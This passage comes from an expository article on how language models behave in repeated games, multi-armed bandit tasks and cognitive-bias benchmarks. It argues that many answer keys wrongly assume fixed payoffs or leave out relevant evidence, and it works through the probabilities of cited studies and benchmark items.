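| Exactly four | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| 0% chance of another | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% chance of another | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75% chance of another | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more when another round was more likely, which makes sense if they expected some partners to reward cooperation. The models' average cooperation hardly changed between a 50% and a 75% chance of another round, even though steady cooperation becomes worthwhile in that range against the partner in the example.

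The clearest mistake in the table would be a mistake with any partner. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game of exactly one round, yet the models cooperated twice as often in the first case. Most of the difference came from Claude 3.5, which cooperated 100% of the time in the first case and 37.5% of the time in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning a possible future encouraged the models to cooperate.

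OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated at most 9% of the time in every condition. Defecting is the right choice for a points-maximizer in a single round. With a 75% chance of another round, it is still right against a partner who always defects or always cooperates, but wrong against one who would have reciprocated cooperation. An evaluator cannot tell from the cooperation rate alone which of these partners the model had.

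In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against a known range of partners. These were ten fixed strategies, including one that copies the opponent's last move and one that chooses at random. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and strategies that scored well became more common in the next phase. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's stayed highly cooperative, which proved disastrous in hostile surroundings. The models' written reasons often mentioned how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent seemed to be using. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main tournaments only once, so the ranking of the companies' models is less certain than the finding that the models took account of their opponents.

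### Learning towards an equilibrium

Players who start far from an equilibrium may still reach one by learning about each other. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves this for agents that work as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and gives each a probability.
2. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the opponent play.
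3. It picks one strategy from the list at random, according to the current probabilities, and plays a best response to it.

The random pick in the last step reflects evidence that language models behave more like samplers than like perfect maximizers. It makes the agent's choices worse than a best response to everything it believes, but Kang shows that the loss is limited. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the strategies on its list probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the loss is at most

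1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

which is the chance that two random picks would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives another 10% can lose up to 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the limit falls to about 0.02. As the agent rules out the strategies that would call for a different response, the loss disappears. If all the players learn in this way, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, at least in the situations that actually arise.

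The proof requires the opponent's true strategy to be on the agent's list and every player to learn. A lone learner facing a fixed program would at best learn to exploit it, much as people did with the lose-stay program, and the two would not reach an equilibrium. The proof also excludes some games in which no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors. Foster's game is excluded for the same reason, so Kang's theorem does not conflict with Foster's results.

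Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation backed by a threat of punishment if the players care enough about the future. Kang's first experiment counted either as a success. Copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played each other for at least 200 rounds in each of five games. In rounds 190 to 200, they always made equilibrium choices in four of the games, even when they answered without reasoning. But in Kang's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns nothing per round from mutual defection and three points from mutual cooperation, so two pairs with the same perfect score for equilibrium play could earn very different amounts.

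A second experiment counted only the choices that belonged to a particular cooperative equilibrium. Agents that answered directly, or only predicted the opponent's next move before responding, never made those choices. Agents that used the three-step method made them at least 99.5% of the time in every game, but with considerable help. The prompt told all the agents which cooperative strategy to expect from the opponent, and software simulated and compared the possible plans for those using the method. When Kang hid the payoffs and let the agents learn them from noisy rewards, the method's success rate fell to between 73% and 79%, still far above the 15% or less for the other agents.

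## Language models learning from feedback

Kang's agents had to learn about opponents who were learning about them. In other experiments, a language model without an opponent chooses repeatedly between a few options, sees the resulting rewards, and tries to maximize their total. Some researchers have concluded from such tasks that models give recent results far too much weight. Relying heavily on recent results is a bias if the rewards are fixed, but it can be sensible if they change.

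Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave 110 people and two small models of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, four tasks, each with two options and 100 trials. Nobody told the players what the options paid, but they saw both payoffs after every choice, so they had no need to explore.

| Task | Option A pays | Option B pays | Better on average |
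|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 (90%) or −10 (10%) | A, by 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 (90%) or 10 (10%) | B, by 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 or 0 (50% each) | 8 when A pays 6, otherwise 0 | B, by 1 |
| 4 | 6 or 0 (50% each) | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | B, by 1.5 |

Each model played in two formats. In the "chat" format, past results appeared only as earlier messages in the conversation. In the "list" format, every prompt also contained a full list of them. The next table gives the percentage of choices that went to B:

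| Task | People | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 74 | 85 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | 28 | 16 | 14 | 33 | 49 |
| 3 | 91 | 96 | 67 | 77 | 59 |
| 4 | 65 | 61 | 50 | 53 | 51 |

On average, people and models made the same mistakes. They mostly preferred B in Task 1 and A in Task 2, as though the rare loss or gain of 10 hardly mattered. They also found the better option more often in Task 3, where it never paid less than the other, than in Task 4, where it paid less half the time.

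### Similar averages from different rules

Horowitz and Plonsky then compared each choice with that of a player who always picks the option that paid more on the last trial. Averaged over the four tasks, the models' choices matched this player's 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and format, compared with 67% for people.

Two invented players show how such different habits can produce similar averages in Task 1. One copies the last winner on 60% of trials and otherwise chooses at random. It picks B 74% of the time and agrees with the last winner 80% of the time, almost exactly like Gemini in the list format (74% and 81%). The other recalls three random past trials and picks the option that did better in them. It picks B unless one of the three was a loss, so it picks B 73% of the time (0.9³), and it agrees with the last winner 68% of the time. People picked B 71% of the time and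 agreed with the last winner 67% of the time.

The trials after a rare event show the difference between the two habits more clearly. When B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it on the next trial and went back to it on the one after. People's reaction was weakest three trials after the loss and then grew stronger again. People also tended to switch after any surprise, even towards the option that had just done badly. Those who had chosen A and saw B lose 10 points moved to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% when B had gained a point. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute the delayed reaction to a search for patterns. They found neither this reaction nor the switching after surprises in the models.

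### Whether the models could have expected change

Copying the last winner works well when a winning and a losing option occasionally swap places, as in the earlier example. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind in which people followed the best rule at 98% of the swaps and macaques at 89%.

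A model that expected payoffs to drift gradually would not forget a loss after one trial, however. Suppose a learner multiplies the weight of every past result by *d* on each new trial, and B has just lost 10 points after a long run of gains. The learner will avoid B on the *k*th trial after the loss if

11(1 − *d*)*d*ᵏ⁻¹ > 1.

When *d* is 0.57, the rate at which past trials lost influence in Yu and Cohen's reaction-time data, the learner avoids B for three trials. To come back after only one, it would need a *d* below about 0.1. (A value very close to 0.9 also works, but only if B has had no other recent loss.)

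A belief in sudden swaps fits the models' choices better. If the last winner wins again nine times out of ten, the last trial contains all the useful information, and B is worth choosing as soon as it has won again. But the results in Task 1 soon contradict this belief. If it were true, a loss would usually follow a loss, but a gain followed 90% of the time. Each of those gains is nine times as likely if the trials are independent as under this belief. After three losses, each followed by a gain, the evidence favours independence by 729 to 1, and a typical player saw about ten losses. Yet the models' choices mostly improved little over the session. The main exception was Gemini in the list format, which learned steadily in Tasks 3 and 4.

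The models' choices are easier to defend in Task 4. If the last winner wins again with probability *s*, copying it earns 7.5*s* per trial, because the winner pays 9 or 6 equally often. Always choosing B earns 4.5, so copying is better if *s* is above 60%. The true value of *s* was 50%, and a hundred trials are barely enough to distinguish 50% from 60%. Both models in the chat format copied the last winner on almost every trial. This lost them money, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad in general.

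Expecting the environment to change would not justify the models' choices in Task 3. When both options have just paid nothing, the last trial gives no guidance, but every earlier trial on which anything was paid favoured B. Even a learner that discounts the past quickly should therefore choose B, as long as it gives those earlier trials some weight. GPT-4o mini in the chat format chose A 41% of the time.

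In Task 2, the same model and format agreed 92% of the time with a player who stays after a positive payoff and otherwise switches, ignoring the other option's payoff. Since A always yields 0, this player leaves it every time, usually loses a point on B, and returns to A. The habit wasted displayed information, but this version still earned more than the others because it happened to choose B more often.

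### Random and directed exploration

In a bandit task, the agent sees only the payoff of the option it picks, so it has to explore. *Random exploration* means choosing somewhat unpredictably, so that apparently worse options get an occasional try. *Directed exploration* means deliberately trying the options the agent knows least about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both by fitting a formula to the choices of people and models:

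P(choose *k*) ∝ exp{β[*Q*ₖ + φ*S*ₖ + ρ*R*ₖ]}.

Here *Q*ₖ is the estimated payoff of option *k*, *S*ₖ is the uncertainty about it, and *R*ₖ is 1 if the agent chose *k* last time and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random exploration, a positive φ means directed exploration, and a positive ρ means a tendency to repeat choices.

Suppose that option X has an estimated payoff of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, while Y has an estimate of 55 and an uncertainty of 10. Leaving out repetition, the formula gives:

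| β | φ | Chance of trying Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 65% |
| 0.2 | −1 | 7% |

Lowering β makes the agent try Y more often by making all its choices less reliable, while raising φ makes it try Y because Y is uncertain.

The first task had two options with fixed average payoffs and lasted ten rounds. When they answered directly, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Asking them to think out loud reduced random exploration and increased directed exploration. More built-in reasoning had the same general effect on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o3-mini ended up with more directed exploration than people. All the agents lost little compared with always choosing the better option.

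The second task had four options and lasted 300 rounds. The options' average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 and then drifted at random, with a slight pull towards 50. Directed exploration matters more here, because an option that the agent has neglected may have improved. Reasoning helped the models again, but even then they showed almost no effective directed exploration. In Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ remained negative. This may reflect a dislike of uncertainty, but an agent that stays with one option for long stretches would also produce a negative φ, because the payoffs of the options it neglects become uncertain.

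People had the lowest *regret*, the total shortfall from the best option in each round. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close when they reasoned. Zhang and colleagues ran each model only 15 times in this task and compared it with 31 people, so small differences between models mean little.

### When the optimal algorithm is the wrong standard

Zhang and colleagues also ran three standard bandit algorithms. One of them, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the algorithm tries that option more often. Mathematicians have proved that UCB does nearly as well as possible over a long session if the payoffs are fixed. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) note in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm's guarantees depend on whether payoffs are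 fixed, drifting or set by an adversary.

In the four-option task, the gap between an option's expected payoff and 50 halves about every 42 rounds. The option that starts at 80 has an expected payoff of 65 after 42 rounds and less than 53 after 150, so an algorithm that averages all its past results will overrate it for a long time. People did better than all three algorithms. An evaluator who treated UCB's choices as correct would have penalised people for making better ones.

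The language models' rate of choosing the option with the best record peaked around round 50, as UCB's did, and they then had to adjust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both committed too early, as though the payoffs were fixed. People's rate was much steadier.

The term "over-exploration" can hide the same assumption, that payoffs are fixed. Zhang and colleagues use a second model in which exploration of an option shrinks in proportion to 1/(*n* + 1)^α after *n* tries. With fixed payoffs, the best α is 0.5, which cuts exploration to a tenth after 99 tries, and a lower value counts as over-exploration. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near zero, so their exploration hardly faded. That is wasteful if the payoffs never change, but an agent should never stop exploring if they drift. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each choice with the options' payoffs in that round.

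### Models that did better than people

Not all the models of that period learned poorly. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five of them (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards. Two decks give large rewards but even larger occasional penalties, and the other two earn more in the long run. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to UCB's performance, which is a reasonable standard here because the decks do not change. A fitted learning model suggested that the language models relied on their accumulated results more than people did, nearly the opposite of what Horowitz and Plonsky found. Most of these models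 were larger, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes. Players knew from the instructions that it could change, but not when. Four of the models beat people and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them.

Those four models made more *perseverative* errors, which come from following the old rule after it has changed, than other errors. People showed the reverse pattern. A perfect player would also make more perseverative errors, so the models' pattern is not necessarily a sign of rigidity. Such a player usually discovers a change by following the old rule once and being wrong, then has an even chance of picking the wrong one of the two remaining rules. It therefore makes about twice as many perseverative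 errors as other errors after a change.

In the third task, players knew the odds and bet a share of their current score on red or blue. People bet less when the odds were poor, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% regardless of the odds. Li and colleagues treat the largest bet, 95%, as optimal because it maximizes the expected score. With a 60% chance of winning, that bet raises the expected score by 19% but carries a 40% chance of losing nearly all of it. Whether people's caution was an error depends on whether the goal was the highest average score, not on any assumption about change.

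### How quickly models forget coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed small open models a sequence of coin flips and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. The coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips, then 25% for another 50. The models' estimates fairly closely matched a version of Bayes' rule in which the weight of every earlier flip is multiplied by a factor γ at each step.

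The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. A model with γ = 0.91 in effect averages about eleven flips, while one with γ = 0.31 uses little more than the last. Forgetting makes an estimate noisier but lets it respond faster to the switch. Ignoring the first few flips, the total squared error over the sequence is roughly

[18.75(1 − γ)² + 0.25] / (1 − γ²).

The error is lowest when γ is about 0.89, so Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2 (both 0.88) and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B (0.91) were close to the ideal for this sequence. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had a γ of 0.31, where the error is more than four times as large. Some discounting was right because the coin did change, but this model discounted earlier flips much too quickly.

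Forgetting does not show that a model believed the coin would change, for the same reason that forgetting did not settle the question for people. Models without instruction tuning also made a plainer mistake. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed heads, they largely ignored this and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%.

### Newer models with fixed odds

Companies have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with fixed odds in which extended reasoning largely removed the habit of forgetting. People and models were given four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then said which one was different.

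A red result multiplies the odds that a button is the special one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. From a starting chance of 25%, one red result raises the probability to 37.5% and one green result lowers it to about 6%. The order of the results doesn't matter, so giving older ones less weight is an error.

A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. People managed about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts, one due to choosing uninformative buttons and the other to drawing the wrong conclusion from the results:

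| Players | Lost through choice of buttons | Lost through conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

With extended reasoning, models weighted old and new results almost equally, as they should. Their remaining weakness was gathering evidence. The best policy was to press the most likely button available, and people followed it more closely than the models did.

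### Newer models when the rules change

Recent studies find that in changing environments, agents often hold on to what they have learned for too long, which is the opposite of recency. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent had to choose among four actions in a series of cases, such as security incidents, where a hidden rule determined which action was best. It could also test cases of its own design at any time. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. One relevant factor was replaced by another, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

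On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Removing the change raised the average score by 6 points, although GPT-6 Sol's score hardly moved. The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 27 points in the first batch of cases after it. Even an ideal agent might lose points in that batch if it had no earlier sign of the change. But in the last two batches, after seeing their results get worse, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their previous level. In 36% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change.

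The most direct way to detect a change is to repeat an old test and see whether the result differs. After the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten tests per episode, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one. Agents that repeated more tests generally identified the change better. But forcing agents to run more tests did not raise their scores, while letting them keep the results of past cases raised the average score by 9 points. As in the button task, the models were better at using evidence than at finding it.

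Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found something similar in command-line agents. They kept the goal the same but changed something a successful solution had relied on, such as a tool or a resource. The agents often encountered evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause or revise their strategy. An agent's own notes may make this worse. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that a written summary can still sound authoritative after a change has made it wrong.

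In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at any time. The working group changed during the session without the agents being told. Ye measured the share of an agent's tool calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplied these shares to get the main score. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14.

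Despite this apparent failure to adapt, GPT-5.5 completed between 69% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the sequence of changes. It usually called the working group together with one or two others. An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of one half, so its score after three changes is 0.125 even if it has completed every task. Extra calls take time and cost money, but they protect an agent against the next silent change, and Ye accepts that focusing on one group is not always best.

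When Ye told the agents to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models barely improved. The instruction is ideal for tools that always work or always fail, but not for tools that fail at random. Suppose one tool works 90% of the time, another works 50% of the time, and neither rate changes. An agent that switches after every failure succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that always uses the better tool.

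### Errors that depend on fixed payoffs

Given the results on these newer tasks, an evaluator can't assume that a language model's typical fault is giving too much weight to recent feedback. But the newer tasks are not reruns of the older ones on better models, so the results don't show that models in general have gone from forgetting too fast to forgetting too slowly.

| Behaviour | If payoffs are fixed and trials independent | If conditions change |
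|---|---|---|
| Discounting old results gradually | Error | Correct, at a rate that suits the pace of change |
| Copying the last winner in Task 4 | Error | Correct if winners win again more than 60% of the time |
| Exploring at a steady rate | Error in a long session | Often correct |
| Calling several tools when one is known to work | Wasteful | Can be worth the cost |
| Choosing A in Task 3 | Error | Error |
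| Gathering uninformative evidence when better evidence costs the same | Error | Error |
| Keeping a rule after repeated bad results | Does not arise if the rule was right | Error |

Returning to B one trial after a loss in Task 1 is harder to judge. It is defensible for the first few losses, when the player can't yet know whether losses come in runs. By the end of the session the player has seen that they don't, so the choice is an error even if the player had good reason to expect change at the start.

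## What rationality benchmarks for language models assume

A researcher who runs a bandit task sets the payoffs and can calculate the best choice from them. Most rationality benchmarks instead consist of short questions about everyday situations. Whoever writes the answer key has to make assumptions about what the question leaves out, and a model that makes different ones can lose points for a sensible answer.

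### Five benchmarks and their answer keys

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides the economic theory of rational choice into 64 abilities, from arithmetic to playing games, and provides 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions from templates, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand. The answer key follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions that includes transitivity. The axioms allow an agent to like or dislike risk, so Raman and colleagues also assumed that every extra dollar is worth the same. They wanted an easily understood reference point, and say they do not believe its answers are right in every circumstance. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models tested, answering 64% of the questions correctly, but it did no better than guessing on the hardest questions, many of which were about games.

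Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, collected questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields. Most of the answer keys come from earlier tests of people. In the competitive games, the equilibrium is counted as the correct answer. Larger models generally did better, but most models did worse than people in the competitive games.

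Some of these scoring keys are hard to reconcile. On a questionnaire about risky activities, less willingness to take risks counts as more rational. But in a lottery question, a model that turns down a bet with a 50% chance of winning $80 and a 50% chance of losing $50 counts as loss averse, and so less rational. The player would gain $15 on average, but the question doesn't specify how much money the player has.

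*The Bias is in the Details* uses 220 scenarios that psychologists helped to write. Each scenario has an answer that counts as biased. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest model. A correct answer can still count as biased, because the scoring does not depend on correctness.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without a trigger, such as an irrelevant number. It scored numerical judgments against the same model's answer without the trigger, and answers about ambiguous social situations against "Cannot be determined". In three models, triggers moved numerical judgments by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Swapping the order of two options changed 30% to 66% of choices.

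Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, also measured the difference between a model's answers to a neutral and a bias-inducing wording. They then added a user's message before the question to see whether a biased user makes a model more biased. A biased message raised the average size of the difference in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a neutral message raised it in seven, usually by more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the difference was 0.35 without a message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one. So for most of these models, the increase came from having a conversation rather than from the user's bias.

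Companies have since replaced the models in all five studies, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The answer keys may stay in use longer, because researchers reuse them. Huang et al. and Weerasekara et al. both took items from the same earlier dataset.

Most of the published items concern a single occasion, so whether probabilities change over time usually doesn't matter. It does matter when a question describes a history, such as a run of coin flips or a surgeon's past results. Other agents appear openly in the games, where the rules and payoffs are usually explicit. In other items they appear indirectly, for example when a question mentions a number somebody chose or a product other customers bought.

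### When the key rules out relevant evidence

In one example from *The Bias is in the Details*, you meet two people, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress pants and a shirt. Which is the therapist? Choosing the person in dress clothes counts as representativeness bias, on the grounds that the two are equally likely to be the therapist.

That would be true only if therapists wore overalls as often as electricians do. Suppose that 30% of electricians and 1% of therapists would turn up in overalls, and that everyone else would wear dress clothes. The scene could then arise in two ways:

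- The electrician wears overalls and the therapist doesn't: 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297.
- The therapist wears overalls and the electrician doesn't: 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007.

The person in dress clothes is the therapist with probability 0.297/0.304, or about 98%. The benchmark's answer key would be right only in an unusual environment, such as a costume party.

In a similar item, a model had to say whether casually dressed Benjamin or formally dressed James was more likely to be a photographer. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin. It acknowledged that clothes aren't conclusive, but said that a style like Benjamin's is more common in creative fields. The answer key gave "It could be either" as correct. This is true in that neither man can be ruled out, but the question was which was more likely.

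These keys affect the main results. Of the eight biases, models did worst on representativeness at every level of prompt detail, with about half to 60% of their answers counting as biased.

A question from *Rationality Check!* has nearly the opposite answer. John is chosen at random from the participants in a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. He lives in a fancy neighbourhood, expresses himself well and spends a lot of time on his career. The answer marked correct is that John is more likely to be a nurse, because there are 199 nurses for every doctor. Even if this description fitted doctors ten times as often as nurses, the odds would still be about 20 to 1 that he was a nurse. This answer would hold in any realistic environment. But a model that uses statistics about groups would be marked correct on this question and "biased" on the one about the therapist.

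Different goals could justify both answer keys. A person may want to be accurate about John but avoid judging the therapist by appearance, even if that means being less accurate. That goal is reasonable, but the question about the therapist doesn't state it. Likewise, "Cannot be determined" is the right answer if the task is to say what a text establishes, but not necessarily if the task is to say what is most likely.

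Language models can follow Bayes' rule and still condemn a person who does the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then revised their estimates after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. Their answers were close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own estimates. But when a hypothetical person reasoned in the same way, the models condemned that person more strongly than people had in an earlier study. A benchmark that marks such reasoning as wrong may therefore reward a model for following a social norm, regardless of how well it handles evidence.

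### Numbers, crowds and offers

In the anchoring example from *The Bias is in the Details*, you read that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, and then estimate the state's population. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since more than 20 million people live there. A model that knows the population has no reason, in any environment, to move its estimate towards the smaller number.

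The answer key is harder to defend when the answerer is unsure. Huang and colleagues describe a model that has to estimate how common a disease is after being asked, "Is it more or less than 80%?" Suppose the model thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, so its best estimate is 40%. If the questioner would be three times as likely to mention 80% when the truth is 70%, the question is evidence, and the estimate should rise to 55%. If the questioner drew the number at random, the estimate should stay at 40%. A benchmark can count any shift as an error only if the item specifies where the number came from.

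The value of other people's choices also depends on how they arose. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop for a user by choosing between two similar products. They added nudges such as the label "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that more than 50,000 customers had bought the product. Such nudges shifted people's choices by about 10 percentage points, while price shifted them by 9 and ratings by 5. Some models' choices shifted by more than 90 points in response to a single factor, and the researchers concluded that agents are "strongly biased choosers".

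Suppose each customer independently picks the better of two products 60% of the time. If one product has sold ten more units than the other, the odds that it is better are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If everyone after the first customer copied that customer, the chance is only 60%, even after 50,000 sales. A model that follows the crowd could therefore be choosing well or doing little better than guessing. The same problem affects tests for the *bandwagon effect*, which Weerasekara and colleagues measured. If the second wording of a question adds that most people favour an option, an unchanged answer is best only when their preference carries no information about which option is better.

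A large shift doesn't necessarily indicate poor judgment. For example, an agent that always buys the cheaper of two equally good products has a price effect of 100 points. In the main experiments, the user had no stated preferences, so it is unclear how much price or ratings should have mattered.

A better reason to worry about the labels is that a dishonest seller could add them regardless of quality, as Cherep and colleagues did. If sellers learn that shopping agents trust a label, they will all use it, and it will no longer distinguish good products from bad ones. A rule of trusting the label could therefore work in a shop with honest sales figures but fail badly in a market where sellers adapt to it.

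Another person's offer can also be evidence, which complicates tests of whether an agent clings to what it already has. In an example from Raman and colleagues, you receive a wallet at a gift exchange and decline to swap it for a friend's hat. You later lose the wallet. At another exchange, you receive a hat, and a friend offers you a wallet for it. The intended answer is presumably to accept, because you preferred the wallet last time.

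This is sensible for new gifts, since your friend probably knows no more about the wallet than you do. Used goods are different. Suppose that half of all second-hand watches are faulty, that every owner of a faulty one tries to swap it, and that only a fifth of the other owners do. Then five out of six watches on offer are faulty, so it is usually wise to keep what you have.

### Missing facts and unstated goals

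In one question from *The Bias is in the Details*, a patient has a fever, a sore throat and fatigue, and thinks it is probably the flu. The doctor sees possible signs of strep throat but says it is too early to tell. Asking for flu medication counts as confirmation bias. Suppose flu is four times as likely as strep before the doctor speaks, and the doctor would be twice as likely to say this to a patient with strep. Flu is then still twice as likely as strep. But if there is a strep outbreak and the two start out equally likely, strep becomes twice as likely as flu. Whether the answer key is right therefore depends on what is going around, information the question doesn't include.

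Another example compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The keyed answer is the first surgeon, since 89% survival is better than 83%. This assumes every patient who survives counts as a success. If some of the second surgeon's patients survived without being cured, that surgeon could have a mortality rate of 5%. The keyed answer also assumes the surgeons operated on similar patients. Giving both records as survival rates for the same kind of patient would fix the question.

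A third offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and an 80% chance of gaining 200 coins with a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the certain coins counts as a bias because the gamble gains 150 on average. That is a good reason to gamble if the aim is to maximize the average and the player can afford to lose. But suppose the player has only 50 coins, the offer returns every day, and anyone who runs out of coins must leave the game. Taking the 100 coins today gives up 50 on average but avoids a 20% chance of missing every later offer.

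Attempts to remove a bias can also rest on assumptions about the environment. Huang and colleagues wrote two versions of an instruction for questions about judgment. One said that earlier examples of similar situations "often provide reliable indicators of future performance", and the other said that they do not reliably predict it. They treated the first as encouraging bias and the second as reducing it, but which one is true depends on the environment. Past results predict future ones well when conditions are autocorrelated but poorly when each outcome is independent.

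They then compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, under pairs of instructions like these. By shifting the activations in the "debiasing" direction, they reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. But when they did this for judgment biases, one model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored up to 19 points lower on tests of other abilities. Part of what they changed may have been how much the models relied on past cases. If so, the shift could make a model worse at any job where past cases are informative.

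### Keys that survive a change of environment

Some items leave little room to defend a wrong answer. In one from Raman and colleagues, a fair coin has come up heads five times in a row, and the question is whether tails is now more likely. It isn't, and doubting that the coin is fair shouldn't change the answer. If there was originally a 1% chance that both sides were heads, five heads raise this to about 24%, and the chance of another head is then 62%. Tails would be more likely only if the outcomes tended to alternate or used up a limited supply, and flips of a fair coin do neither. Drawing cards from a shuffled deck does use up a supply, so after five red cards the next card is black with probability 26/47, or 55%.

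In one transitivity item, you prefer playing tennis tomorrow to running, and running to swimming, and have to say whether you would rather play tennis or swim. All the preferences concern the same day, so the options are unlikely to change between comparisons. Another item lists two preferences between meals and asks which further preference is consistent with them. Because the question is explicitly about consistency, nothing about the restaurants could change the answer.

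Researchers can test whether a model follows some rules of probability without knowing any facts about the world. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment that checked whether GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. The sums were systematically off, as people's often are. A similar test works for any two events A and B, because P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). If a model's probabilities break these rules, they cannot all be correct in any environment.

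An answer key can also remain correct when the opponent changes. Zhou and colleagues included a game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. They treat zero as rational because it is the Nash equilibrium. A stronger reason is that zero can never lose with two players, because the lower number always wins. With three players, zero can lose. If the others choose 20 and 60, zero loses to 20, while 21 would win.

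The scoring is less convincing than the answer key. Against an opponent who chooses 50, choosing either 40 or zero wins the full prize, but 40 gets a rationality score of 0.6 and zero gets 1. The prompt also describes the model's opponent as human, when it is a copy of the same model. This doesn't change the best choice here, but it could in a repeated game where the right move depends on how the opponent will respond.

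Finally, the order of the options can affect a model's answer. When Huang and colleagues gave models opinion questions, the models chose the first answer 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Order can be informative in a list of search results, where the best match often comes first, but it is no evidence of which opinion a respondent holds.

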